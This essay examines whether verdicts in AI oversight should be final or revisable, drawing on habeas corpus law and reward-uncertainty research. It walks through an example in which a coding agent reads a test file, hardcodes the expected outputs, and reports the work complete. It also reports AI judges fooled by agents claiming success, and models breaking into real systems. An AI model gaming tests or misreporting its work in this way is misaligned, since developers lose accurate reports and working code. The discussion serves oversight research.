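# Should verdicts in AI oversight be final or open to later revision?

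## What counts as a verdict, and how verdicts turn out to be wrong

AI oversight means checking what AI systems do, both during training and once they are in use. Much of that work ends in a judgment. A paid annotator marks one chatbot answer as better than another. A test program passes or fails a piece of code. A safety team decides how serious an incident was, or an outside evaluator concludes that a new model lacks some dangerous ability. Some of these judgments turn out to be wrong, often after people and programs have acted on them, and the overseers must then decide whether to revisit them. This problem is much older than AI. Courts follow a doctrine of finality and, with a few exceptions, will not reconsider a closed case even if it was decided wrongly. Many institutions let the people affected appeal. Machine-learning engineers sometimes replace bad labels in their training data.

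A verdict is a recorded judgment on a piece of model behavior that something else then relies on. For example, an engineer issues a verdict by entering a low score in a file that a training program reads, but not by remarking over lunch that an answer looked off. The grader is the person, test program, or other AI model that issues the verdict.

A grader can err by passing bad behavior (a false pass) or by rejecting good behavior (a false fail). *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of automatic graders, defines the false pass rate as the probability that the grader passes a response given that the response is wrong, and the false fail rate as the probability that it rejects a response given that the response is right. Both rates depend on what "right" means. If a right answer must rest on valid reasoning, then a grader that passes a response with a correct final number but an error in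 its reasoning has made a false pass.

### Training labels, incident rulings and evaluation verdicts

A training label is a verdict that a developer uses to train a model. Annotators, test programs and AI judges all issue them. A common form is the preference: an annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number. The usual recipe, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets it out, ties the chance that answer A beats answer B to the gap between their scores:

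$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The reward model gives two answers with equal scores the same chance of being preferred, and gives an answer that scores 2 points higher than another about an 88% chance. Training adjusts the model until these probabilities fit the annotators' choices as closely as possible, so a mistaken choice also shifts the scores of similar answers.

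In reinforcement learning, the model then writes several answers to one prompt, the grader scores each, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. For code, a set of tests often replaces the reward model, scoring 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Zhang (2026) points out in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* that this treats every pass as correct. Nothing inside the training loop corrects that assumption. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) work out conditions under which reward rises while correctness falls. They also show that a developer in general cannot detect wrongly accepted answers from what they observe during training, and needs outside information, such as an audit.

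By the time anyone finds a bad label, its effects may have spread far. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models came to use goblins and gremlins so often in their metaphors. A reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality had scored outputs with those words higher than outputs without them in 76.2% of the datasets the company audited. The signal applied only when that personality was on, but use of the words grew at nearly the same relative rate when it was off. Text full of such creatures also turned up in the fine-tuning data of a later model, GPT-5.5. Deleting a bad label from a dataset does not change a model that has already been trained on it.

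An incident ruling is a finding about what happened in an event, how serious it was and what caused it. The developer's staff usually issue it, but sometimes an outside investigator or a regulator does. Engineers use it to decide what to fix, and affected organizations use it to decide what to clean up. It also informs decisions about models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists investigations of serious incidents among the inputs to its risk assessments. A wrong or missing ruling takes effect more slowly than a wrong label because it acts through people's decisions, but nobody repairs damage they don't know about. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes break-ins by the company's models into real companies' systems. The earliest happened in April, but Anthropic found the break-ins only in a July review, and the two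 victims it had managed to reach had not noticed them.

An evaluation verdict is a test result or a conclusion drawn from one. It may be a score on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method) or a statement that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Developers, academics and independent evaluators issue these verdicts. To use them in release decisions, a developer sets thresholds in advance, tests the new model, and restricts or delays it if it crosses one. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, limited deployment and development by risk level, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in a database of AI policies. Scores are also used well beyond the release they were meant for. Model announcements routinely reported scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, for about a year and a half before OpenAI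 dropped it because of faulty tests and leaked solutions, as described in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

### One transcript, three wrong verdicts

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent, a model that can read and edit files and run programs, to write a function that computes postage from a parcel's weight and destination. Ten tests check the result. After a few failed attempts, the agent opens the test file, which lists ten parcels and their expected prices. It then writes a function that returns the listed price for each of those parcels but can't compute the price of any other. All ten tests pass, and the agent reports that the function is complete.

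Programmers call this special-casing. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) has a category for it, in which the agent reads the expected outputs from the test file and returns them instead of computing them. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) document agents that memorized the visible tests in lookup tables. The researchers measure such behavior with held-out tests, which the agent never sees and which combine several features at once.

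The transcript, the full record of what the agent read, wrote and ran, now goes to three places.

Training uses the pass as a label. Suppose the developer sampled eight attempts at the postage task and the seven honest ones failed. Only the lookup table scored above average, so the training step makes the model more likely to produce it and less likely to produce the honest attempts. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls it almost tautological that cheating gets stronger when it succeeds in training.

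In monitoring, a program that scans a transcript for break-ins and damage, and finds neither, can close the run as routine and miss an incident of misalignment. Such incidents are easy to miss because reporting rules mostly start from harm. After OpenAI's agents left a wiki full of their own posts, The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* noted that European reporting rules also did not cover misalignment without a security incident or measurable harm. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* reported that OpenAI said the standards for when and how to share such incidents still needed defining.

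In evaluation, the postage task belongs to a benchmark, and the model gets credit for solving it. A single task hardly matters, but there may be many like it. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and found that 28.5% had tests weak enough for a wrong solution to pass. Across 134 submissions to that benchmark, models scored about 14 percentage points higher on the weakly tested tasks than on robust ones of similar difficulty. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 4,487 passing attempts on five coding benchmarks and found that 34.4% violated some requirement of the task. These violations include honest oversights as well as cheating, and the rate ranged from 7.6% on one benchmark to 53.6% on another.

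METR (2026), an independent evaluation organization, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considered neither number robust. It still judged that the model fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, relying on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend.

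Three months later, somebody reads the postage function and the evidence is plain. *The Verification Horizon* (Wang et al., 2026) lists code that branches on sample inputs or expected strings as the observable sign of this behavior. But by now a model has trained on the label, the monitoring log shows a clean run, and the score is in a release document.

### Five ways a verdict comes to look wrong

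What went wrong with the postage verdict depends on how the grader reached it, and the cause affects what a second look can achieve.

A verdict can be wrong because the grader missed a fact in the record. For example, a reviewer might read the agent's closing message and the test results but never open the code. AI judges often make this mistake. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 27 AI judges recordings of agents operating computers, each already labeled by three people. The judges rejected good runs far less often than they accepted failed runs in which the agent announced success. On the hardest recordings, the best judge chose correctly between two possible answers less than 70% of the time, and the average judge did so 52% of the time. Because the evidence is already in the record, a more careful reading can correct the verdict.

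A grader can also see all the evidence and misapply the standard. For example, the reviewer notices the lookup table but approves the run because the tests pass, despite instructions to judge whether the function works. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar example for preferences, in which a labeler rewards a wrong answer for its confident tone. It also warns that two reasonable annotators may disagree, so a differing second opinion does not prove that the first was a mistake.

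A faulty instrument causes a different problem because it affects a whole batch of verdicts. The ten postage tests, for example, pass every lookup table that any agent submits. Random grading errors partly cancel out over a training run, and Zhang cites work in which models tolerated error rates of up to 15% with little loss, but a weak test passes the same wrong program every time. To measure the effect, Zhang trained the same small model against two sets of tests, one with about three tests per task and the other with about a hundred. Of 2,821 programs that earned reward from the weak tests but failed the stronger ones, close to half (47.57%) were actually wrong, so the stronger tests were also imperfect. The harm from the weak tests was slight, as the model trained with the stronger tests finished only 0.20 percentage points ahead on new tasks. These were models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters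 trained for 400 steps, and Zhang claims nothing beyond that scale, but the result is a reason to measure the damage from weak tests before working to fix them.

Sometimes the grader made no mistake but didn't know the later consequences. OpenAI says that one "little goblin" in one answer was harmless, even charming. The problem was that these mentions accumulated across model generations, which a grader could not have discovered by checking a single answer more carefully.

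Finally, the standard may have changed. Suppose the developer allowed agents to read test files in March and banned it in June. In March an agent read the postage tests and then wrote a function that works for every parcel. (The *Escalation channels* experiment also allows agents to read the tests but not edit them.) That run fails under the June rule, but the March pass is not an error. It correctly recorded that the run met the rules in force, and nobody has since learned anything new about the run or the grader. Calling it an error would overstate how often the grader is wrong and would fault people for following the rules they had. The developer may still want a June verdict on the March run, to compare old models with new ones. That second verdict should be recorded next to the first, with a note of which rule it used.

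This line is harder to draw when the original standard was vague. Yao and colleagues describe a task that asked for output to go to a named file. The reference solution handled file names containing a colon and many agents' solutions did not, but the instructions only hinted at this and no test covered it. It is unclear whether those agents broke a rule or the auditors added one later. Yao and colleagues blame the instructions and let the pass stand, which seems the right default wherever the instructions supported both readings at the time. Jain's audit for the coding company Cursor, *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, raises a similar doubt. It found that 63% of one model's successful solutions on a benchmark had retrieved the known fix instead of deriving it. Whether those were false passes depends on whether the test's rules forbade looking up the answer.

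### Record, consequence and rule

"Fixing" a wrong verdict can mean three things. The developer can correct the record, by changing the postage run from pass to fail in its files with a date and a reason. It can try to undo the consequences, by retraining the model, withdrawing the score or telling whoever relied on it. And it can change the rule for future cases, for instance by keeping the tests where agents can't read them. Any of these can happen without the others. Correcting an entry takes almost no work once somebody knows it is wrong, while retraining a large model may be impractical.

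The goblin case shows that the rule, the record and the consequence can be revised separately. OpenAI changed the rule by removing the reward signal, and it corrected the record that later models would learn from by filtering creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding product that suppressed the goblins without removing the underlying problem from that model. Incident rulings can also be revised in part. Anthropic later revised its account of its models' break-ins, adding a fourth incident and attributing to misalignment what it had first attributed mainly to operational failure. It also added new pre-release tests, but none of these changes could reverse the break-ins. So a verdict can be open in one respect and final in another, and a lab that corrects a label may reasonably decline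 to retrain.

Whether a practice of revisiting verdicts is worth having depends on its burden, how easily someone can game it, and how many errors it corrects. The burden includes reviewers' time and the disruption to everyone who relied on the old verdict. A developer can game the practice by contesting only unfavorable results, and an agent can game it by learning what the second reviewer looks for. The count of corrected errors has to be net of the new ones that revision introduces. Yao and colleagues built a cheaper version of their audit that reuses each new test on every other attempt at the same task. On three benchmarks, it cost $4,037, against roughly $26,000 for the full audit, and caught 72.4% of the bad passes that the full audit had caught. It overturned 1,863 passes in all, but the full audit agreed with only about half of those reversals.

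## The case for letting verdicts stand, even when they may be wrong

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the philosopher H. L. A. Hart compared a court's decision to a scorer's ruling in a game. Players can't challenge a goal once the scorer has recorded it, and for the purposes of the game the score is whatever the scorer says it is. But the scorer has a duty to apply the game's scoring rule as well as possible, and can make a mistake in applying it. Hart therefore rejected the argument, made by some legal theorists, that the law is whatever the courts say it is because courts have the last word. According to *Final But Not Infallible* (1998), a paper on the logic of judicial decisions, Hart accepted that people could play a game with no rule except the scorer's choice, but he considered it a different game, which he called "scorer's discretion".

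The distinction applies to the postage function from the previous section. A developer may let the function's pass stand and leave the model trained on it unchanged, but still count the pass as an error when estimating how often the tests give wrong verdicts.

A model in training, however, is close to playing a game of scorer's discretion, since the training algorithm treats every pass the grader gives as correct. The scoring rule exists only outside the training loop, in written instructions and in the minds of the people who wrote them. If those people lose track of the rule, nobody can say that the grader was mistaken.

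### Is it correct to comply with an incorrect verdict?

Kristan (2018), in *Another way to meet Hart's challenge*, objects that Hart's account produces a paradox. If a final decision binds people even when it is legally incorrect, then it is legally correct to comply with what is legally incorrect. Kristan avoids this by denying that final decisions can be legally mistaken. On this view, judges present each decision as agreeing with the authoritative sources of law, and a critic of a final decision is challenging that presupposition rather than proving a legal error.

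The paradox looks weaker once we separate the two acts. Suppose a scorer records a goal although the ball never crossed the line, and an assistant then puts 1–0 on the board. The scorer misapplied the scoring rule, but the assistant correctly followed a different rule, which is to display whatever the scorer records, so there is no contradiction. *Final But Not Infallible* reaches a similar result for courts. A false finding of guilt makes a person guilty as far as the institution is concerned. Its falsity is a reason to invalidate it, but it remains valid until somebody does. The paper also quotes the philosopher John Searle, who says institutions work this way because the argument over the truth has to end somewhere so that the next steps can proceed.

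Similarly, an engineer who trains on the approved version of a dataset is following the lab's procedure correctly even if some of the labels are wrong. This seems to answer Kristan on the logic, but knowing that two rules apply is little help to an engineer who has read the postage function and is about to train on its passing verdict. Hart's distinction allows that verdict to be both mistaken and binding, but it doesn't settle how bad a mistake has to be before the engineer should stop the run. Kristan's alternative is less useful here, though, because a lab that could never call a final verdict mistaken would have trouble computing an error rate from its closed cases.

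### Why a reversal is not proof of an error

In *Brown v. Allen* (1953), Justice Robert Jackson wrote of the US Supreme Court, "we are infallible only because we are final". The case concerned habeas corpus, a procedure in which a court makes a jailer justify holding a prisoner. People convicted in US state courts can use it to challenge their convictions in federal court after their ordinary appeals have failed. Jackson thought that federal judges were reopening state convictions too freely.

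Read literally, Jackson's remark is the view Hart rejected, but the surrounding passage makes a narrower claim. Whenever one court reviews another's decisions, it reverses some of them because judges on different courts differ in outlook, so a reversal doesn't prove that the second court did better justice. Jackson added that a court above the Supreme Court would reverse many of the Supreme Court's reversals. The same caution applies to any audit of AI verdicts that reports how many it overturned. For instance, the full audit by Yao and colleagues did not support about half of the reversals in their cheaper audit.

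Jackson also distinguished a ruling's effect on the parties from its authority in later cases. When the Supreme Court declines to hear a case, the lower court's judgment stands for the parties, but Jackson thought the refusal should carry no weight as a precedent. Even the Court's full decisions are less permanent than the famous remark suggests. *The Claim of Judicial Finality*, a law review article, argues from more than two centuries of cases that the Court's constitutional rulings lack finality, partly because the Court makes mistakes. A lab can apply Jackson's distinction by letting a doubtful pass stand for one training run without treating it as an example of what graders should pass next time.

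### Bator's argument and the replies to it

*Brown v. Allen* came to mean that federal courts could rehear constitutional claims that state courts had already fully considered. The law professor Paul Bator attacked that practice in a 1963 article. In *The Theories of Federal Habeas Corpus*, Lee credits the article with the most completely developed theory of the subject. Bator thought that a federal court should step in only if the state courts had failed to give the prisoner a full and fair hearing, for example because a mob dominated the trial or the judge refused the defendant a lawyer. As Lee describes the theory, even a prisoner who could prove innocence would have no claim in federal court after a fair process and would have to ask the governor for clemency.

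Bator started from the premise that nobody can ever be sure a particular court found the correct answer to a legal question, even if one exists. Any later court could be wrong too, so if the possibility of error were enough to justify another hearing, the hearings would never end.

This defeats a demand for certainty, but it doesn't show that a second look is useless, and Bator conceded that repeated litigation might come closer to correct results. How much closer depends on who reviews and what they review. Suppose a grader has issued 1,000 verdicts, of which 100 are wrong, and a second grader of equal accuracy replaces them all. With an error rate of 10%, the second grader corrects 90 of the 100 wrong verdicts and spoils 90 of the 900 right ones. There are still 100 errors. Now suppose the second grader looks only at 100 verdicts against which somebody has produced evidence, and that half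 of these are wrong. The second grader corrects 45 and spoils 5, so total errors fall from 100 to 60 for a tenth of the work. (The example assumes that the two graders make mistakes independently. If they share blind spots, the second one corrects fewer.)

Henry Friendly, a federal appeals judge, proposed a filter of this kind in a 1970 article titled *Is Innocence Irrelevant?* Friendly shared many of Bator's worries and complained that prisoners challenging their convictions almost never suggested that they were innocent. The article proposed that a prisoner seeking habeas corpus should normally have to make a "colorable" showing of innocence, meaning a plausible one. Courts could then dismiss most petitions quickly and spend their time on the few that might involve an injustice. Wood (2020), in *The Enduring Challenges for Habeas Corpus*, lists the exceptions that Friendly allowed, where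 a prisoner would not need to claim innocence:

- The criminal process itself had broken down, as when the defendant had no lawyer at a critical stage.
- The claim rested on facts outside the trial record, such as a prosecutor's knowing use of perjured testimony.
- The law had given the defendant no chance to raise a constitutional defense at trial or on appeal.
- A later change in constitutional law was so fundamental that it applied to old cases.

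If a prisoner is probably innocent but had a fair trial, Bator would leave the conviction to the governor, while Friendly would let a court look at it again. Judges still disagree about how far such review should go. Pryor (2020), in *The Great Writ and Federal Courts*, reads Wood as wanting federal courts to hear innocence claims from state prisoners who identify no violation of federal law, and calls that a solution in search of a problem.

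Bator's second reason was that review uses up the legal system's money and its intellectual and moral resources. The habeas figures give this some support. Wood reports that federal courts handled 541 petitions in 1953, 9,063 in 1970 and 16,902 in the year to September 2019. Courts ultimately granted relief in 0.82% of a sample of noncapital cases filed in 2003 and 2004. Jackson had already pointed out another problem. When most petitions are worthless, judges read all of them superficially and come to distrust the good ones.

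A low success rate can't show that few convictions are wrong, however, because it also depends on how strict a standard the courts apply. Wood counters it with the 2,471 exonerations in the United States since 1989. They came nearly eleven years after conviction on average, and almost always through proceedings after the ordinary appeals. Closing every case at the end of those appeals would have denied most of these people relief. Wood also grants that the number is tiny compared with a prison population of about 1.49 million.

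*Beyond Finality* (Kim, 2013) argues that courts count the cost of hearing a challenge but tend to ignore the cost of keeping someone in prison longer than the law provides. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, compares upholding a criminal judgment to approving a six- or even seven-figure check that taxpayers must cover. Kim's longer abstract, in Wrongful Convictions Blog's *New Scholarship Spotlight* (2012), reports from limited data that direct appeals generally save a substantial amount relative to their cost, and that some states quite possibly save more than they spend.

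The argument is convincing about direct appeals and about plain mistakes in sentencing, which are cheap to fix. It is less convincing about habeas corpus. If every successful petition saved $500,000, a success rate of 0.82% would save an average of $4,100 per petition filed, which might not cover the cost of handling it. But Kim does show that leaving a verdict alone also has a cost, which may fall on someone other than the reviewer.

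Bator also worried that state judges who know a federal court will have the final say may lose some of their sense of responsibility, and with it what he called "inner subjective conscientiousness". Lee describes a rival theory that judges try harder to follow the law when their rulings may be reviewed, because they dislike being overturned. The Jotwell review likewise suggests that judges and prosecutors might take more care if their cases could come back to them. Lee calls the rival theory's premise an empirical supposition, and Bator's seems to be one too.

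Courts often refuse to hear an objection on appeal that the lawyer failed to make at trial. *Does It Matter Who Objects?* explains that such rules give the parties more reason to prevent errors, because they leave fewer chances to correct them. Kim doubts that this changes much in criminal defense. A lawyer could stay silent about an error and save it for appeal, but this rarely works because courts give no relief for errors that didn't affect the outcome. Most other mistakes happen because public defenders have too little time and money, which a stricter deadline doesn't fix. On this account, finality improves the first decision only when the people making it have the means to do better.

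Bator's remaining reason was that some matters have to be settled. The threat of criminal punishment is supposed to deter, and he thought the threat would weaken if the state could never finally impose the punishment. *A Vulnerable Justice* (1999) describes the lack of such finality in Chinese civil procedure. The rules nominally allowed two hearings. But under a procedure called trial supervision, a court could decide the same case again any number of times, with no time limit, so someone who had won a lawsuit could not safely treat the money as theirs.

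Kim replies that the traditional deterrence argument relies on the assumption that prisons rehabilitate people, which social science has undermined. People are also more willing to obey a legal system they consider fair, so refusing to correct errors may weaken compliance. Sarma's *Finality is Not the Last Word* (2026) draws on the work of a division of the New Orleans district attorney's office. From 2021 to 2024, its prosecutors waived finality in many old cases so that courts could consider the merits or the two sides could agree on a new plea. Sarma concludes that finality should be a tool that officials use at their discretion, not the presumption. The New Orleans experience is good evidence that an office can usefully reopen selected cases, but weaker evidence of what would happen if every prisoner could demand the same, because the prosecutors chose which cases to reopen.

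### Which reasons apply to AI oversight

The argument from uncertainty is stronger for some AI verdicts than for others. An engineer can run the postage function on an eleventh parcel and watch it fail, whereas nobody can rerun a robbery. Where such a check exists, the argument that no procedure yields certainty is a poor reason to skip it. The argument is stronger when the verdict is about which of two chatbot answers is better or how severe an incident was, since competent graders disagree about these and a second opinion may only reflect a different outlook. Jackson also objected to letting a prisoner "litigate again and again exactly the same question on the same evidence". This is a practical problem with AI judges, because they can give different answers about one transcript on different runs, and a developer who reruns the judge until it returns a pass learns nothing about the transcript.

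Verdicts in AI oversight are often much easier to review than court verdicts. Friendly feared that long delays made fact-finding unreliable, but a stored transcript doesn't fade as a witness's memory does. The software the agent used may no longer be available, however. A lab can regrade thousands of transcripts without calling anyone to testify. The main expense is acting on the new verdicts, especially if that means retraining a model.

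Kim's point about the harm of leaving errors in place matters here because that harm varies so much. Training on weak tests did very little harm to Zhang's small models, so a large relabeling project would hardly be justified at that scale. But the gap that Rajan found in benchmark scores could change which model a customer buys, and recomputing a score takes far less work than retraining. The case for finality is therefore weaker for benchmark scores than for incident rulings that need a skilled investigator, since reviewing old incidents leaves investigators less time for new ones.

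Bator's worry about responsibility doesn't apply to a test program, which runs the same way whether or not anyone will check it, but it could apply to the people who write the tests, label the data and investigate incidents. They might take less care if they expect someone else to fix their mistakes later, or more care if they expect someone to find them. A lab can find out more easily than a court can. It could tell a random half of its annotators that reviewers will recheck their labels, give everyone some items with known answers, and compare the two groups' error rates.

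In AI oversight, the main reason to settle verdicts is practical. A prisoner or a litigant wants to know that the matter is over. A model may have no such interest, though some people in the process do, such as an engineer whom an incident ruling blames for a break-in. Engineers who want to compare two training methods have to train on the same data. If somebody corrects the labels between the two runs, the engineers can't tell whether the new method or the new labels made the difference. Release decisions also have to be made on incomplete evidence. METR, for instance, had to judge GPT-5.6 Sol against OpenAI's threshold without a time-horizon estimate that it trusted, and it would never have decided if it had waited for evidence that nothing could later overturn.

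These needs justify only a fixed version or a fixed date, not permanent finality. A lab can freeze version 1 of a dataset, use it for every comparison in a project, keep a public list of labels later found to be wrong, and correct them in version 2. In Hart's terms, version 1 is final for that project but not infallible. A release decision can likewise stand as the decision made on a certain day, with a record of the evidence available then, while the evaluation behind it remains open to correction.

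How much protection a final verdict deserves should also depend on how the grader reached it. Bator defended finality only after a full and fair hearing, although Lee notes that neither Bator nor the justices who adopted the theory ever defined one. Kovarsky (2016), in *Preclusion and Criminal Judgment*, finds a similar condition in the traditional rules for civil judgments from another jurisdiction, under which a court refuses to rehear a matter only if it independently determines that the first court used a reliable process. Many AI verdicts would fail that test. An AI judge that read an agent's closing message and never opened the code has not given the case a full hearing, so Bator's argument does not support a lab's refusal to review the verdict.

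## Treating a verdict as evidence that can be reinterpreted

To revise a court's verdict, somebody normally has to reopen the case. A learning system can instead keep the verdict and revise what it infers from it, for instance after learning that the grader passes almost anything. It can do this only if it treats a pass as evidence that the behavior was good, which may later turn out to be weak. If it treats a pass as the definition of good behavior, whatever passes is good, however lax the grader.

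### Reward as definition, reward as evidence

Ordinary reinforcement learning treats the reward as the definition of success, just as the score in Hart's game of scorer's discretion is whatever the scorer says it is. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) attributes reward hacking to this practice of "treating an uncertain reward signal as ground truth".

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) develops the alternative. In its example, an engineer, Alice, writes a reward for a robot that should reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think about lava because the places she has in mind contain none. A robot that takes her reward literally may drive through lava if it encounters any.

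Their method has the robot infer from the reward which goals could have led Alice to write it. The robot gives a candidate goal more weight if Alice's reward produces behavior that meets that goal well in the environment she designed it for. That environment had no lava, so goals that forbid lava fit as well as goals that ignore it. The robot is therefore uncertain about lava in particular, and if it also plans cautiously, it drives around the lava. In simulated grid worlds, this worked substantially better than taking the reward literally.

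Ten passed tests of the postage function likewise show what the developer wanted for ten parcels. They are as consistent with "return these ten prices" as with "compute the price of any parcel", and only background knowledge about why people want postage functions favors the second reading.

One objection is that a verdict can be evidence only if there is a fact for it to be evidence of. *The Specification Trap* (2025) discusses assistance games, a related approach in which an AI system estimates a person's utility function (a ranking of outcomes by how much the person values them) and defers to correction. Such a system can represent uncertainty about which utility function the person has, but not the possibility that the person has none. This hardly matters for postage, where a price is right or wrong, but it matters more for a preference between two chatbot answers, where there may be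 no settled fact for the label to be evidence of.

### Uncertain feedback and reinterpretable feedback

In 2020, Abram Demski, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *Learning Normativity*, a research agenda that assumes any piece of feedback may be wrong. His main example is how children learn language. They hear plenty of mistakes, and nobody can give them a complete set of rules, yet nearly all of them learn to speak correctly and to notice errors.

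Demski asks for uncertain feedback and reinterpretable feedback, which are easy to confuse. With uncertain feedback, people can say how sure they are. They might tell the system that a picture is 90% likely to show a cat, or state only how strong their evidence is and let the system combine it with its other information. Later evidence about the picture can then outweigh their feedback. With reinterpretable feedback, the system can also learn that a whole type of feedback means something other than it first assumed. It might learn that a person's feedback gets worse right before lunch, or that people who call something "weird" sometimes mean "unusual" and sometimes "bad".

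A numerical example shows the difference. Suppose that a certain kind of behavior is good with probability 0.7, and that a grader passes 95% of good behavior and 20% of bad behavior. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a behavior is good once it has passed:

$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.7 \times 0.95}{0.7 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times 0.20} = \frac{0.665}{0.725} \approx 0.92$$

An auditor then runs the grader on behavior already known to be bad and finds that it passes 60% of it. Only one number in the formula changes:

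$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.665}{0.665 + 0.3 \times 0.60} = \frac{0.665}{0.845} \approx 0.79$$

After the audit, every pass the grader has issued is weaker evidence of good behavior, even though nobody has looked at the cases again. Among 1,000 passes, the lab should now expect about 213 bad behaviors instead of 83, although it can't tell which ones they are. Fails are weaker evidence too, because the lab should now estimate a 23% chance that a failed behavior was good, up from 13%.

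The system can make this correction only if it has recorded the pass and which grader issued it, because it can't recompute the figure from 0.92 alone.

The figure of 0.79 also assumes that the lab's starting estimate of 0.7 didn't come from the grader's own verdicts. If the lab had worked backwards to it from the grader's overall pass rate of 72.5%, the estimate would need correcting too. With the corrected error rate, that pass rate implies that only about 36% of the behavior is good, and a pass then raises the probability to 0.47. So a lab should check where its starting estimate came from before it trusts the smaller correction.

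Error rates this high occur in practice. *Checking the Checkers* reports an AI judge that passed 33.6% of wrong answers to a set of math problems and failed 16.2% of right ones. A pass from that judge would raise the probability that an answer is right from 0.7 to about 0.85. A grader's error rates can also change. Another grader in the survey rejected 68% of wrong answers at first, but only 17% once the model writing the answers had become stronger. If it passed 95% of right answers throughout, a pass would have raised the probability from 0.7 to 0.87 at the start, but only to 0.73 at the end. An estimate of a grader's reliability should therefore include the date and the name of the model whose answers were graded.

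A correction can also be more detailed than a single error rate for each grader. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose modeling what evaluators believe an AI system did, to interpret their feedback more reliably. A reviewer who read only the agent's closing message approved the postage function it described. That approval is good evidence that the reviewer wants a working function, but it isn't evidence that they want a lookup table.

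### Why Demski's own model could not reinterpret feedback

Demski also sketched a formal system to meet these demands. Its building block is the quantilizer, which takes a pool of mostly safe options and picks at random from the best-scoring few percent. Because it doesn't always pick the top-scoring option, scoring errors do less damage. In Demski's model, quantilizers select systems that supply the scoring rules and pools for further quantilizers, and this repeats until another round would change nothing. People steer the process by giving feedback that changes its starting point.

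The model can't reinterpret past feedback, which Demski considered its most significant problem. Somebody has to translate each piece of feedback into a change to the starting point, and "this update is fixed forever". If the system later learns a better way to read human feedback, it doesn't reread the feedback it has already absorbed that way. In the example above, it would go on treating the old pass as worth 0.92 whatever the auditor found.

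A follow-up post, *Recursive Quantilizers II*, proposed a fix in which the system keeps all feedback in one store. The system interprets the feedback literally in the first round, then reinterprets all of it in each later round using its understanding from the previous round.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who debated the proposal with Demski in the comments, thought that any such system faces a dilemma. If the order of feedback matters, bad early feedback can lock in a bad way of interpreting everything that follows. If the order doesn't matter, the system can't get better at interpreting feedback over time. Demski answered that the trainers could restart from scratch whenever new feedback arrived. The system would then have all the feedback from the beginning, and would still interpret it more intelligently in later rounds.

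Shah was not persuaded, and the two gave up looking for the source of their disagreement. Demski's answer seems to escape the dilemma as stated, because the improvement happens between rounds rather than between pieces of feedback. But it is resource-intensive, and Demski conceded that restarting after every interaction would be intractable.

### Is uncertain feedback good enough?

Shah also doubted that systems need reinterpretable feedback, since merely treating feedback as uncertain often helps. Researchers usually do this by assuming that people tend to choose the better option but make more mistakes when the options are close in value. The formula that turns annotators' preferences into reward scores applies this assumption to choices between two options. Shah added that training that interprets feedback crudely can still produce a model that interprets instructions more subtly.

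Demski replied that the assumption works well for current systems but would mislead a much more capable one. The assumption implies that whatever people most often choose is best, which is false wherever mistakes are more common than correct choices.

Experiments collected in *Checking the Checkers* suggest that each of them is right about a different kind of error. In one, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, and the model still reached 72% on a math benchmark, compared with 76% with clean rewards. However, a different model collapsed when they flipped 30%. In another experiment, researchers gave a grader a systematic flaw, so that it wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python". The model learned to exploit the flaw, and its accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. Allowing for random mistakes does not protect against this kind of flaw, which the postage tests also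 have.

Later work makes the uncertainty more specific. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, replace the reward model's single score with a range of plausible scores. If these follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², training should use the lower value

$$\tilde{r} = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

where β is the weight that training puts on keeping the model close to its original version. With β at 0.5, an answer with a mean score of 2 and a variance of 1 counts as 1, while an undisputed answer with the same mean still counts as 2. One way to get the range is to train several reward models and see how far they disagree.

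As Hahami and colleagues point out, the penalty helps only if the variance reflects what the reward models don't know. If they all make the same mistake, they will agree on a bad answer and it will keep its high score. Standard preference training also discards annotators' confidence, because an annotator who is 51% sure and one who is 99% sure leave the same label. So Shah's position looks reasonable where errors are mostly random, or where the lab already knows which verdicts to doubt. Where errors are systematic and nobody has noticed them, the lab needs an audit and a way to apply the findings to old verdicts.

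Shah's other objection concerns feedback about feedback. A person can say that an answer is bad, that reviewers are less reliable before lunch, or how to tell whether a reviewer is unreliable, and so on to higher levels. Demski wanted a system that could learn at every level. Shah thought that people reasoning this abstractly often miss considerations that would be obvious in a concrete case. Demski agreed that this was a significant barrier but hoped that the system would generalize across levels, since some lessons, such as not manipulating people, apply at all of them. The objection is serious for an unlimited hierarchy but much weaker for the audit in the example, which goes up only one level and runs the grader on concrete cases.

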